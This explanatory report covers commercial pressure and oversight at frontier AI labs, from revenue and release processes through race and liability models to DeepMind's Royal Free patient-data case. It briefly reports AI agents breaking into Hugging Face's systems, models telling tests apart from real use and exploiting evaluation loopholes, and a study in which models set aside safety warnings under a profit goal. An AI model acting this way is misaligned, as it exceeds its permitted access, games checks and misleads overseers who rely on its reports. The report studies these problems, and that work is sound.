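# Commercial pressure and oversight in frontier AI labs

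## How frontier AI labs earn money and who oversees them

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, exist mainly to do this, while Google DeepMind, Meta's AI laboratory and Elon Musk's xAI belong to larger businesses. All of them sell their models, which exposes them to commercial pressure to release earlier or more widely. This pressure comes from revenue, rivals, investors, customers and spending commitments. Oversight, which works against this pressure, is any arrangement that lets someone other than the team shipping a product check, delay, change or stop it.

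Since 2015, commercial pressure and oversight have come into conflict over hospital patient records, pirated books, a chatbot's flattery of its users, sexualised images, a Pentagon contract and AI agents that broke into other companies' systems. The disputes differ considerably in their law and facts, but each involved a product with money at stake and a question about who had the authority to delay it.

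### What a lab sells

The simplest product is a subscription, in which a person or an office pays a monthly fee to use the chatbot. Software developers rent the model itself through an application programming interface (API), which lets their own programs send it requests. They usually pay by the token, the small unit of text, code or image that a model reads or writes. The newest products are agents, which carry out tasks of many steps, such as writing and testing software, with little supervision, and can use a great many tokens. In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic took in $26.3 billion from metered use, 79% of its revenue, and $6.9 billion from subscriptions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

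OpenAI also has a very large consumer business. About 100 million people, or 8.5% of its weekly users, paid for ChatGPT in the third quarter of 2026, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026), and the company began showing advertisements to users earlier that year. Two big cloud companies, Amazon and Google, invest in Anthropic, and both of them, along with Microsoft, sell it computing power, resell Claude and compete with it, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026).

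Research and product are hard to separate because a new model is both a research result and something to sell. OpenAI's sales surged after it launched GPT-6 in September 2026 and then stalled, largely because GPT-6.2 had a lacklustre debut, according to unnamed people cited in a Wall Street Journal report in the Hindustan Times, *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). One of them said November sales were nearly 20% below the company's internal outlook.

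AI labs also use the models they sell in their own work. Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator thezvi reads the company's core plan as using AI to build better AI, with the warning that it will lose to rivals if it fails. If that reading is right, a lab may still use a model it withholds from customers to build the next one.

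### The sums involved

Anthropic's figures are better documented because it listed its shares in November 2026 and so had to publish a prospectus (Form S-1). A company files this document with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public, and it includes the risks the company sees. US rules require a prospectus to include audited accounts for full years, but the 2026 quarters are unaudited, as Rijo noted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). Anthropic's 2025 totals reached the press through a draft that Reuters saw, which the Los Angeles Times summarises in *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing*. Nolan (2026) reports the company's cash position in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

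OpenAI is still private and files no public accounts, so its latest quarterly figures come from press reports of an investor presentation. Its 2025 figures come from documents that the journalist Ed Zitron obtained, which Jacobs goes through in *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*.

Both companies also quote a run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. Because they are growing so fast, it can be much higher than the revenue they booked over the past year. Anthropic's run rate was $81 billion on 31 October, according to BOL News' *Anthropic IPO*, but the company had booked only about $35 billion in the twelve months to the end of September. OpenAI calculates its run rate by adding active subscriptions to a yearly projection of recent usage.

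| | Anthropic | Basis | OpenAI | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue, 2025 | nearly $4.6bn | Draft prospectus; Los Angeles Times | $13.07bn | Leaked documents; Jacobs |
| Operating loss, 2025 | about $8bn | Draft prospectus; Los Angeles Times | $20.92bn | Leaked documents; Jacobs |
| Revenue, July–September 2026 | $16.96bn | Filed, unaudited; Rijo | about $10bn | Press reports of an investor presentation; PYMNTS |
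| Operating loss, same quarter | $567m | Filed, unaudited; Rijo | $10.9bn | One unnamed source; PYMNTS |
| Run rate | $81bn, end of October | Prospectus; BOL News | $50bn, end of November | Unnamed sources; Hindustan Times |
| Cash and similar, end of September | $146.6bn, including a credit line | Filed; Nolan | more than $130bn | Company statement; Hindustan Times |
| Spending commitments | $895.4bn, nearly all for computing | Filed; EconoTimes | about $750bn by 2030, for computing | Press report, no source given; Hindustan Times |

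The revenue rows somewhat overstate Anthropic's revenue relative to OpenAI's. Anthropic counts sales through cloud partners in its own revenue, whereas OpenAI counts only its share of some such sales, according to the Russian-language report *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026). Anthropic's headline net loss of $23.3 billion for the quarter makes the business look far worse than it is, because most of the loss is an accounting charge that grows as the company's valuation rises.

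Of Anthropic's total commitments, $69.8 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026, about twice what the company earned in the twelve months before. Roughly half the total falls due by the end of 2030, whether or not the next model has passed its tests. According to EconoTimes, some contracts are take-or-pay, so Anthropic may owe the money even if it doesn't use the machines, although arrangements worth $213.8 billion carry termination rights or unmet conditions.

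Neither company is close to running out of money. OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027, according to unnamed sources in CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026). At that pace, its reported reserves would last about three years. Anthropic raised roughly $105 billion, before fees, from its listing and the private share sales alongside it. The usual figure of $107 billion, as in WKNO's *AI giant Anthropic raises more than $100 billion in record-setting IPO* (2026), includes shares sold by existing holders, who keep the proceeds. A delay of a few weeks would not bankrupt either company. The pressure comes from the growth investors already expect and the computing capacity the labs have already ordered.

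### From training run to release

A release passes through roughly seven overlapping steps: training, internal tests, outside tests, safeguards, sign-off, launch and monitoring. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a company account that outsiders cannot fully check, groups them into three stages: research, deployment to employees and deployment to customers. A model needs a safety review to advance from one stage to the next.

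During training, OpenAI keeps its frontier models in sandboxes, closed computing environments with no live internet access. It rebuilt its research systems this way after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. The lab alone decides almost entirely whether to delay a model at this stage, since outsiders seldom know which models are in training or how far along they are. OpenAI says it has paused internal training when it needed more time to meet its standards.

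Pre-deployment testing checks a model for dangerous abilities and behaviour before customers get it. The lab's safety framework, a published policy, sets out which safeguards are required for the capabilities found in testing. Anthropic's framework is the Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework. In September 2026, OpenAI concluded that its flagship model Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that this finding called for stronger safeguards under the framework.

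A bad test result can therefore delay a launch, but the lab usually runs the test itself, and it also set the threshold and can change it. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was already revising its framework in August, after Astra neared the critical level. A revision may well tighten the rules, but the company that decides on it also wants to sell the model.

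Outside tests depend on what the lab lets the testers see. An embedded evaluator is an outside researcher who checks a lab's safety work from inside, with access comparable to an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised such access in September 2026. OpenAI then published a plan under which outside evaluations could last weeks or months, according to Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti*. In November the company signed up Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

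Apollo's team of six has four months to look for signs that models covertly work against their developers. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes terms that let OpenAI ask Apollo to redact confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four evaluators seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Von Arx seems right that this falls short of an employee's access, though it is more than an outside tester would have with a few weeks at the finished model.

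Safeguards take time to build and use computing power. Constantin estimates the compute overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%, and computing power used for monitoring cannot also be used to serve customers.

At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the risks and recommends safeguards, and the chief executive or someone he designates decides whether to sign off on a release. A Safety and Security Committee on the board of the non-profit OpenAI Foundation can halt a release even when the model meets the company's own thresholds. The equivalent process at Anthropic is less clear. The law scholar Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, that he could recall no explicit mandate in the company's prospectus for deferring such decisions to the board.

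When a lab launches a model, it publishes a safety report called a system card, or a model card at Google. It then monitors the model and strengthens its safeguards as problems appear in use, an approach called iterative deployment. There is a good reason for this, since no laboratory test reproduces use by millions of people, but it also lets a company sell a model before fixing its problems. After launch, the lab can still restrict or withdraw the model, and customers, regulators and courts have a released product they can respond to.

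### Law, ethics and the people who can say no

Laws on matters such as copyright, data protection, product liability and securities bind a lab whether or not it agrees to them, and courts or agencies enforce them. Ethics here means the limits a company sets for itself, including safety frameworks. Regulatory oversight is an authority's power to inspect a lab or stop its work, and a country can have many laws that apply to labs but very little oversight of them.

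Internal and public oversight sometimes overlap. A lab can change its own safety framework, but if it misdescribes that framework to investors in a prospectus, it may be liable under securities law. OpenAI's safety committee gets its explicit power to halt a release from a memorandum the company signed with California's attorney general, so a public authority helped shape what would otherwise be a purely internal arrangement.

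From the inside of a company outwards, oversight takes these forms:

- The safety team tests models and recommends. It knows the most and has the least independence, because the company can reorganise it. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026; OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*.
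- The board can overrule or dismiss the chief executive. Both OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must by law balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. That gives directors room to put safety ahead of profit in a given case, without telling them when to do it.
- A trust or foundation chooses the directors. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of financially disinterested trustees, can elect a majority of the company's directors, four of seven, while the founders keep 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters. The OpenAI Foundation can appoint and remove every director of the OpenAI business, but many of its own directors also sit on that company's board.
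- Outside evaluators test the model and may publish what they find. They have no power to stop a release, and they work on terms they have agreed with the lab.
- An auditor examines the company's conduct. An independent audit is a check by an outside body of whether a lab follows its own framework or the law, so a lab could pass one with a weak framework that it follows faithfully.
- A regulator can demand documents, impose fines or block a product, as far as its statute allows. The US Securities and Exchange Commission had to declare Anthropic's registration effective before the public sale of shares could go ahead, a step that Anthropic (2026) recorded on 18 November. That power concerns the shares and what the company tells investors, and it does not extend to whether Claude is safe to release.
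- A court can award damages or order a company to stop. It needs someone to bring a case first, which usually means that the product is already out and the claimant says it has done harm.

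## Why a lab may release a model sooner than is good for the public

Courts make a lab pay only for harm that someone can prove, so a lab deciding whether to test for another month expects to pay for only part of the damage a bad release could do. If it waits, however, it bears the whole loss of sales. An early release can therefore be profitable for the lab and bad for the public, even if nobody at the lab is careless.

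### The delay calculation

Suppose a firm has a finished model and could either sell it now or spend another month testing it. The firm's choice depends on three quantities:

- m is the profit the firm loses by waiting.
- d is the fall in the chance of serious harm that the delay brings, for example because the extra tests reveal a fault that engineers can fix.
- L is the part of the harm that the firm itself would pay for, through damages, fines or lost customers.

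The firm gains by waiting only if m is smaller than d × L. Society should compare its own cost of waiting with d × H, where H is the whole harm, whoever suffers it. Society's cost of waiting isn't the same as m, because if customers buy a similar model from a rival that month, the firm loses profit but the public loses very little.

In an invented example, a month's delay would cost a firm $200 million in profit and cut the chance of serious harm by 2 percentage points. The harm would come to $50 billion, of which the firm would pay $2 billion. Waiting would save the firm an expected $40 million (2% of $2 billion) and society an expected $1 billion (2% of $50 billion). The firm releases the model without waiting because it won't give up $200 million to save $40 million. The public would be better off with the delay unless waiting cost the public more than $1 billion.

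Liability law can change the firm's decision by raising L, the amount of the harm that the firm bears. Here the firm would wait only if L were at least $10 billion, because 2% of $10 billion is the $200 million it loses by waiting. Audit and disclosure laws can also raise L if they make it easier to prove what a lab knew.

A rule that made rivals run the same tests would lower m, because fewer customers would leave during the month. If m fell to $30 million and L stayed at $2 billion, the firm would wait, because the expected saving of $40 million would be larger than m. An agreement between labs might have the same effect, where competition law allows it.

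Better tests raise d, but in this example the firm would wait only if d reached 10 percentage points, and testing has been getting less reliable. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of existing research with guidance from more than 100 experts, notes that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. If a model can tell that it is being tested, an extra month of testing may reduce the risk very little. The extra testing would then be a weak reason to delay the release, both for the firm and for the public.

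### Insurance as a way to raise L

A company can't pay out more than it has, so L is capped at what the company can pay. Lawyers call a firm judgment-proof when its assets wouldn't cover the damages it might owe. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asks whether compulsory insurance could deal with this problem in frontier AI.

An insurer that covered the whole $50 billion in the example would need to charge about $1 billion more for a model released without the extra month of tests, so the firm would wait. However, this works only if the insurer can tell a well-tested model from a badly tested one and prices the policy accordingly. If the premium is the same either way, insurance makes things worse because the insurer now pays for the accident, a problem economists call moral hazard.

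Insurers can limit moral hazard by making the client pay the first part of any loss, inspecting its safety work, or refusing to cover a client that ignores their standards. They don't always do this well. Critics cite insurers that underpriced risks to win business or encouraged clients to treat safety as a box-ticking exercise.

Trout therefore favours requiring developers to insure only against the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies usually exclude. A specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by its policyholders, would cover the few major developers. The mandate would bar pure captives, which are insurers that a company sets up to insure itself. Trout works for an AI insurance company that could gain from such a rule, though he states that it did not fund the research. Pricing the insurance looks like the hardest part, because insurers have no record of AI catastrophes to work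 from.

### Racing to be first

The calculation so far treats m as fixed, but m depends on what rivals do, and they face the same choice. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this interaction.

In this model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability c between 0 and a maximum μ, then chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the winner's safety level. The losers' precautions do not affect these probabilities.

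A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. For companies, enmity means how much they lose by coming second.

When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, all n teams choose the same safety level s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning rather than losing is worth s × e to the team, so it gains εse/μ. It also loses ε/n, because disaster is now more likely in the cases where it would have won anyway. Teams keep cutting safety until the gain equals the loss, at s = μ/(en).

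The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. When μ and e are both 1, the chance is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. Extra teams make the race more dangerous because each team is then less likely to win, and so has less to lose by cutting its precautions.

The result depends on whether the teams know each other's capabilities. If each team knows only its own, the weaker teams take larger risks. If everyone's capability is public, the leader takes only as many precautions as it can without letting the second team overtake it, so a closer race is more dangerous. The percentages below follow from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

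| Teams | Enmity (e) | Maximum capability (μ) | Disaster risk if teams know nothing | If each knows its own capability | If all capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

The race is safer when there is less enmity between teams and when skill matters more relative to cutting corners. Adding teams usually makes it more dangerous. But when teams know only their own capability and skill matters much more than cutting corners, adding teams can make the race safer, because a weak team that takes risks is less likely to win.

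In every row of the table, the risk is lowest when labs don't know how capable their rivals' models are. Frontier labs publish test scores and can try each other's products, so their situation is closer to the last column, where labs know their rivals' capabilities. This creates a problem for oversight, because outsiders also need to know what the models can do, and publishing that information also informs rival labs.

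The model is too simple for its percentages to serve as forecasts. It has a single race with a single prize, whereas real labs release AI models every few months and can earn billions in second place. It has no customers, courts or regulators, and every unit of safety reduces speed by the same amount. Armstrong and colleagues suggest refinements, such as letting enmity vary between rivals and making teams uncertain about one another. Their conclusion that closer and more numerous rivals tend to weaken precautions seems more dependable than any of the numbers.

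### What it takes to stop a race

In later models of the AI race, the rivals move more than once. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) analyses a game between two developers over many rounds. In each round, a developer that plays safe advances 1 step and one that plays unsafe advances 1.5, according to *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which uses the same game. A developer that always plays unsafe may lose all its winnings at the end.

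If both developers always play safe, each earns 59 points. A developer that cuts corners against a safe rival earns 121.6 points multiplied by its chance of avoiding ruin. It is therefore stable for both to play safe only if a developer that cuts corners faces at least a 51.5% chance of ruin. It is stable for both to cut corners until that chance passes 92.1%. Between the two figures, either outcome can last, and each developer's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

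The points are invented, but they suggest that a penalty may have to be very large to stop a race by itself. In the middle range, a rule that moved both developers to safe play at once could hold, since neither would then gain by going back.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) finds a similar pattern in a model of two firms that can change speed at any time. Racing is no longer an equilibrium when the danger is high enough, and at intermediate levels both racing and slowing down are possible. Patience and faster progress in safety research favour slowing down. A lab whose investors want rapid growth has less room to be patient.

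*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) compares restraint by one lab with a rule that applies to all labs. It models three labs that choose how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable, in the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If the labs race, this period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. A common rule would lengthen the period to 69 months and cut the chance to about 4%.

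If only one lab slows down, its rivals slow down only partially, and the risk falls much less than if every lab slowed down. Requiring every lab to spend 25% of its computing power on safety, with no limit on speed, would still leave the risk at 53.6%.

Gan presents these figures as illustrations. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also sets the strength of the commercial contest so that the labs race at the assumed speed, so the finding that the contest explains most of their haste follows partly from that choice. The comparison between one lab and all three is more useful, though it also depends on how Gan's model divides the prize.

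### Selling a model to other businesses

Race models leave out the customers, but *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) includes them. One upstream provider sells access to its model to several downstream firms, which use it while competing with each other. In the paper's example, the downstream firms are travel agencies with customer-service chatbots, and a chatbot that gives bad legal advice about cancellations damages its agency's reputation.

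The provider first decides how much to spend on safety, then bargains with each firm over its fee. The firms add their own safety training and compete for customers. In the basic version, only the firms pay for accidents, so the provider gains from a safer model only through higher fees, and it has to share that gain with the firms.

In an invented example, a $20 million improvement would save ten agencies $3 million each. It is worth making because it saves $30 million in all. But if bargaining gives the provider half the savings, the provider receives $15 million and loses $5 million on the work. The agencies would gain by jointly paying more, but each negotiates alone, and Tsoy finds that this kind of bargaining doesn't produce that extra payment.

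Competition between the downstream firms can instead raise spending on safety. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes business from its rivals, so each firm spends more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. This effect is limited because fierce competition also cuts the profits that pay for safety. In the model, a provider invests more when it charges a flat fee than when it charges by the token, which is how Anthropic charges for most of its sales.

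A minimum safety standard never lowers safety spending in Tsoy's model, but a very strict one could slow adoption or drive the provider out of the market. Fines raise safety spending but reduce the provider's profits, while subsidies raise both at public expense.

The model covers everyday errors, such as toxic output and unqualified advice, and explicitly excludes catastrophes. It also assumes that downstream firms are similar and that enforcement is perfect. An extension that makes the provider liable for accidents gives similar results. The main lesson for frontier labs is that a business customer's demand for safety may only partly influence the provider, even when the customer knows exactly what it wants.

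### Evidence from experts, companies and AI models

There is much more theory than evidence about how labs decide when to release a model. Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but that most risk management remained voluntary. In most places, then, companies decided for themselves how long to test a model, and those same companies would lose sales if testing delayed its release.

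In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks in a three-round Delphi study in late 2025. In a Delphi study, people answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their ratings. The experts rated severity only for risks within their expertise.

One of the risks was "competitive dynamics", meaning that companies or states race to deploy AI and become more likely to release unsafe systems. It scored 3.49 out of 5 for severity, tied for the highest score with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. On average, the experts gave it a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe (for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses) by 2030 if organisations carried on as before, and about a 7% chance if they took pragmatic, cost-effective precautions.

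These are opinions about the future, and the category includes rivalry between states as well as commercial pressure. The experts may have pictured quite different precautions. Competitive dynamics did not make the top five when all the experts could name their three greatest concerns. The fall of about 10 percentage points was among the largest in the study, which may mean the experts consider the problem fixable. Saeri and colleagues caution that a risk with a higher starting figure also has further to fall.

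The experts rated users and the wider public as most vulnerable to nearly all the risks, and assigned the main responsibility for addressing them to governance bodies and developers of general-purpose AI. These ratings fit the delay calculation well because they imply that much of the harm (H) falls on people who have no say in the release date.

*Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (Frimpong, 2026) is a comparative case study of Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. Frimpong concludes that all four had visible ethics or safety structures, but that these lost influence over decisions as competition grew. Reviewers had less time, could often only advise, and shared responsibility with so many other departments that it was unclear who made the final decision.

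Frimpong's study is useful as a list of ways oversight can weaken, but its method can't do much to show that competition caused the weakening. He worked alone from public documents and press reports, without interviews or internal records. He chose companies partly for their known controversies and strong competitive pressure, so the study has no comparison company with less controversy and pressure. He found little visible conflict at Microsoft but still counts it as a case of the same risk. His Google evidence includes the departures of the ethics researchers Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell in 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT set off the current race.

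*The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026) gives cleaner evidence about a narrower question. In its experiment, eight AI models reviewed safety documents for a fictional maker of cleaning products. Each document contained an ambiguous warning, such as a rising number of workplace accidents, and a reassuring comment from a company expert. Some prompts also said that the main objective was to maximise profit and warned against both needless alarms and missed risks.

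Over 3,600 trials, the models dismissed the risk 6.8 percentage points more often with the profit goal. They recommended sending 60.5% of cases to the board, down from 74.4%. They almost always acknowledged the risk in their written reasoning, but with the profit goal they more often used financial arguments to set it aside. An equally forceful safety goal produced almost no shift. Three AI models graded the answers, and one of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was also among the eight models tested. The AI graders agreed with two human reviewers about as well as the reviewers agreed with each other.

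Claude, Gemini and Qwen showed almost no effect, and every model reported clear dangers whatever its goal. All eight models date from 2025, and in So's experiment they received one document at a time, which is simpler than work in a real company. The experiment also can't show how lab managers behave. But in a lab that uses AI in its own work, a model with a revenue goal might pass fewer borderline safety reports to the people who could delay a launch.

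### When the market rewards caution

Commercial pressure can also favour waiting. Companies that build products on a model want it to be reliable, and may leave after a serious failure. Those lost sales are part of L. In the delay example, if a harmful release drove away another $8 billion of profitable business, L would rise from $2 billion to $10 billion, which would make the delay worthwhile without a new law. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) includes this effect in a race model where customers may find out that a developer ignored safety and then refuse its product altogether.

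This argument is strongest when the buyer suffers the failure and can trace it to the lab. A law firm will notice if its AI assistant invents a court case. But the victim of a cyberattack that a stranger carried out with the same assistant may never have been a customer, and so can't respond by cancelling a subscription. Trout similarly argues that market forces help to limit product accidents and small risks, but do much less about catastrophes that harm outsiders.

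Delaying a release also keeps useful products from people. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems each week, and describe useful applications in healthcare, research and education. A lab collects only some of the value its users get, so the public can lose more from a delay than the lab does.

If the month's wait in the example cost the public $1.5 billion, releasing at once would be better, because the delay prevents only $1 billion of expected harm. But a firm legally liable for the full $50 billion would still wait, giving up $200 million in profit to avoid $1 billion in expected damages, and the public would be $500 million worse off. Full liability leads the firm to the right choice only if its lost profit is close to what the public loses by waiting. An early release can also delay the benefits if misuse or malfunctions erode trust and slow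 adoption.

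## Google DeepMind: patient records in 2015 and a late safety report in 2025

Google bought DeepMind, a London research laboratory, in 2014. In 2015 DeepMind began work on Streams, a phone app for hospital staff treating acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. Hospitals test for it by measuring creatinine in the blood, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail, and the National Health Service (NHS) had already published a standard formula for identifying worrying results. But at the Royal Free Hospital in north London, clinicians read results in batches and laboratory staff telephoned the wards. Streams applied the formula to each result as it arrived and sent an alert to a specialist's phone, with the patient's earlier results and medical history.

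DeepMind said the app used no machine learning. The dispute was about the patient data DeepMind received while it was still building and testing the app.

### A contract wider than the app

Clinicians from the Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust, the public body that runs the hospital, approached DeepMind in July 2015. On 29 September the trust and Google UK signed an eight-page agreement that gave DeepMind identifiable records of about 1.6 million patients and a live feed of new records. The High Court's judgment in a later lawsuit, *Prismall v Google UK* (2023), dates the bulk transfer to October, while *Google DeepMind and healthcare in an age of algorithms* (Powles and Hodson, 2017) dates it to 18 November. The data, which DeepMind received without the patients being told, included every blood test from the previous five years and diagnoses unrelated to kidneys, such as broken bones.

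Besides the Streams app, DeepMind's agreement with the trust covered tools for detecting and diagnosing illness "across a range of diagnoses and organ systems", and it set no limit on using AI on the data. In January 2016 the two sides signed a non-binding memorandum about a longer partnership. In Powles and Hodson's reading, DeepMind wanted a place to test products, advice on what to build and, above all, data for machine-learning research, while the trust hoped to gain prestige from working with a famous company. DeepMind's incentive was to gain an early position in a new market, since delaying Streams would not have lost it any existing sales.

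Both sides moved quickly, and according to Powles and Hodson, neither consulted the data protection regulator, the body that approves health research or the medical devices regulator before the transfer. The only outside check came after the transfer, when NHS officials reviewed a form in which DeepMind had assessed its own data security. Live tests began in December 2015, although the app didn't have the registration that a medical device needs. DeepMind stopped using the app for part of 2016 until the registration was complete.

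DeepMind announced the project in February 2016 without mentioning how many records it held. The magazine *New Scientist* revealed the scale in April. In June the privacy group medConfidential complained to the regulators, as it recounts in *Google DeepMind deal with the Royal Free Hospital broke the law* (2017).

The trust and DeepMind defended the transfer as "direct care", for which a patient's consent can be implied. A surgeon, for example, can pass a patient's notes to a nurse without asking because the patient would expect it. The trust argued that the same rule covered DeepMind, since any of the trust's patients might develop a kidney injury. But by the trust's own figures, the condition affects roughly one in six inpatients, and the records included people who had left the hospital years earlier or had died.

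Fiona Caldicott, who advised the health service on confidentiality as National Data Guardian, rejected the argument in December 2016. In her letter, *Sharing of information by the Royal Free with Google DeepMind* (National Data Guardian, 2016), she argued that developing a tool for treating patients isn't direct care, even if the finished tool will provide it, and that patients would not have expected their records to go to DeepMind for that purpose. The trust maintains that it shared the data only for clinical safety testing. Taylor and Wilson added this position as a correction to their account in *Reasonable Expectations of Privacy and Disclosure of Health Data* (2020).

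### What the Information Commissioner decided

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, ruled in July 2017 that the trust had broken the Data Protection Act 1998. Inside Privacy's *UK hospital DeepMind trial failed to comply with UK data protection law* gives the reasons. The ICO rejected the direct care argument, so the tests lacked a proper legal basis. Patients didn't know about the transfer, so they couldn't use their right to object. The trust had not shown that it needed to hand over 1.6 million records, and its agreement with DeepMind did too little to limit the data or its use.

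The ICO ruled against the Royal Free because it treated the trust as the data controller and DeepMind as its data processor. Under the Act, a controller decides why and how to use personal data and carries the main legal duties, while a processor only follows the controller's instructions. Powles and Hodson had written before the ruling that DeepMind was arguably a joint controller, because it chose how to store, structure and analyse the data and had expertise that the trust lacked. The first contract placed few restrictions on DeepMind, which gives their argument some support, but the ICO did not adopt it.

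According to the ICO's *Royal Free* (2017), the announcement of the ruling, the regulator asked the trust to do four things:

- establish a proper legal basis for the project and any future trials;
- explain how it would keep its duty of confidence to patients in future trials;
- complete a privacy impact assessment;
- commission an outside audit of the trial.

The ICO imposed no fine, and the trust could go on using Streams. The maximum fine was £500,000, or about 31 pence per patient. The law firm A&O Shearman points out in *ICO investigation into the Royal Free's use of patient data* that a fine would have required a breach likely to cause substantial damage or distress, which would have been hard to show.

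Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Dominic King, who worked on its health projects, responded on the same day in *The Information Commissioner, the Royal Free, and what we’ve learned* (2017). They stressed that the trust had stayed in control of the data and that nobody had questioned the data's security. They also admitted that in their "determination to achieve quick impact" they had underestimated the rules on patient data. By then, DeepMind had replaced the 2015 agreement with a much fuller contract and begun publishing its contracts with hospitals.

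By July 2019 the trust had done what the ICO asked. It had also satisfied the ICO that clinical testing needed large volumes of data to keep patients safe, according to the ICO's *Royal Free NHS Foundation Trust update, July 2019* (2019). That weakens the complaint that DeepMind received far too many records, but it doesn't affect the finding that patients should have been told. The ICO still disagreed with the outside auditors about how to assess confidentiality. The auditors had considered the clinician's conscience, but the ICO thought the accepted practice was to consider what the patient would expect.

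### Whether the app helped patients

The evaluation of Streams compared the Royal Free Hospital before and after the app was introduced, and compared both periods with Barnet Hospital, a hospital in the same trust that did not have the app. Staff at the Royal Free also had a specialist response team and a new treatment protocol, so the results reflect all three together.

Staff in the emergency department missed 33 of 266 cases of acute kidney injury (12.4%) before the change and 8 of 242 (3.3%) afterwards. But in *Evaluation of a digitally-enabled care pathway for acute kidney injury management*, Connell, Montgomery and colleagues (2019) found no immediate change in deaths or in how many patients recovered their kidney function, which was the study's main measure. Barnet was running its own improvement projects at the time, which may have hidden a benefit.

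*Implementation of a Digitally Enabled Care Pathway (Part 1)* (Connell, Raine and colleagues, 2019) again found no effect on recovery, this time among patients who developed the condition after admission. The average cost of care fell by £2,123 a patient, but the estimate ranges from £222 to £4,024 and excludes the cost of the technology. Suleyman and King co-wrote both evaluations, which makes the modest findings easier to believe.

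Streams was a useful alert system, but it was not proven to improve survival or recovery. Waiting for proper approval would have meant staff went on missing cases for longer. The ICO nevertheless called the legal failures avoidable, and DeepMind's next projects with London hospitals support that view. Those were research projects that used anonymised records and had approval before the work started. An alert app has to identify patients, so DeepMind couldn't have anonymised the records for Streams, but it could have consulted the regulators first.

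### The failed compensation claim

Andrew Prismall, a former Royal Free patient, tried to win damages from Google and DeepMind for everyone in the dataset. He dropped his first claim, under data protection law, in January 2022, after the UK Supreme Court blocked a similar mass claim against Google. He then sued for misuse of private information through a representative action, in which one person sues for a whole group without each member having to join. Everyone in the group must have the "same interest" in the claim.

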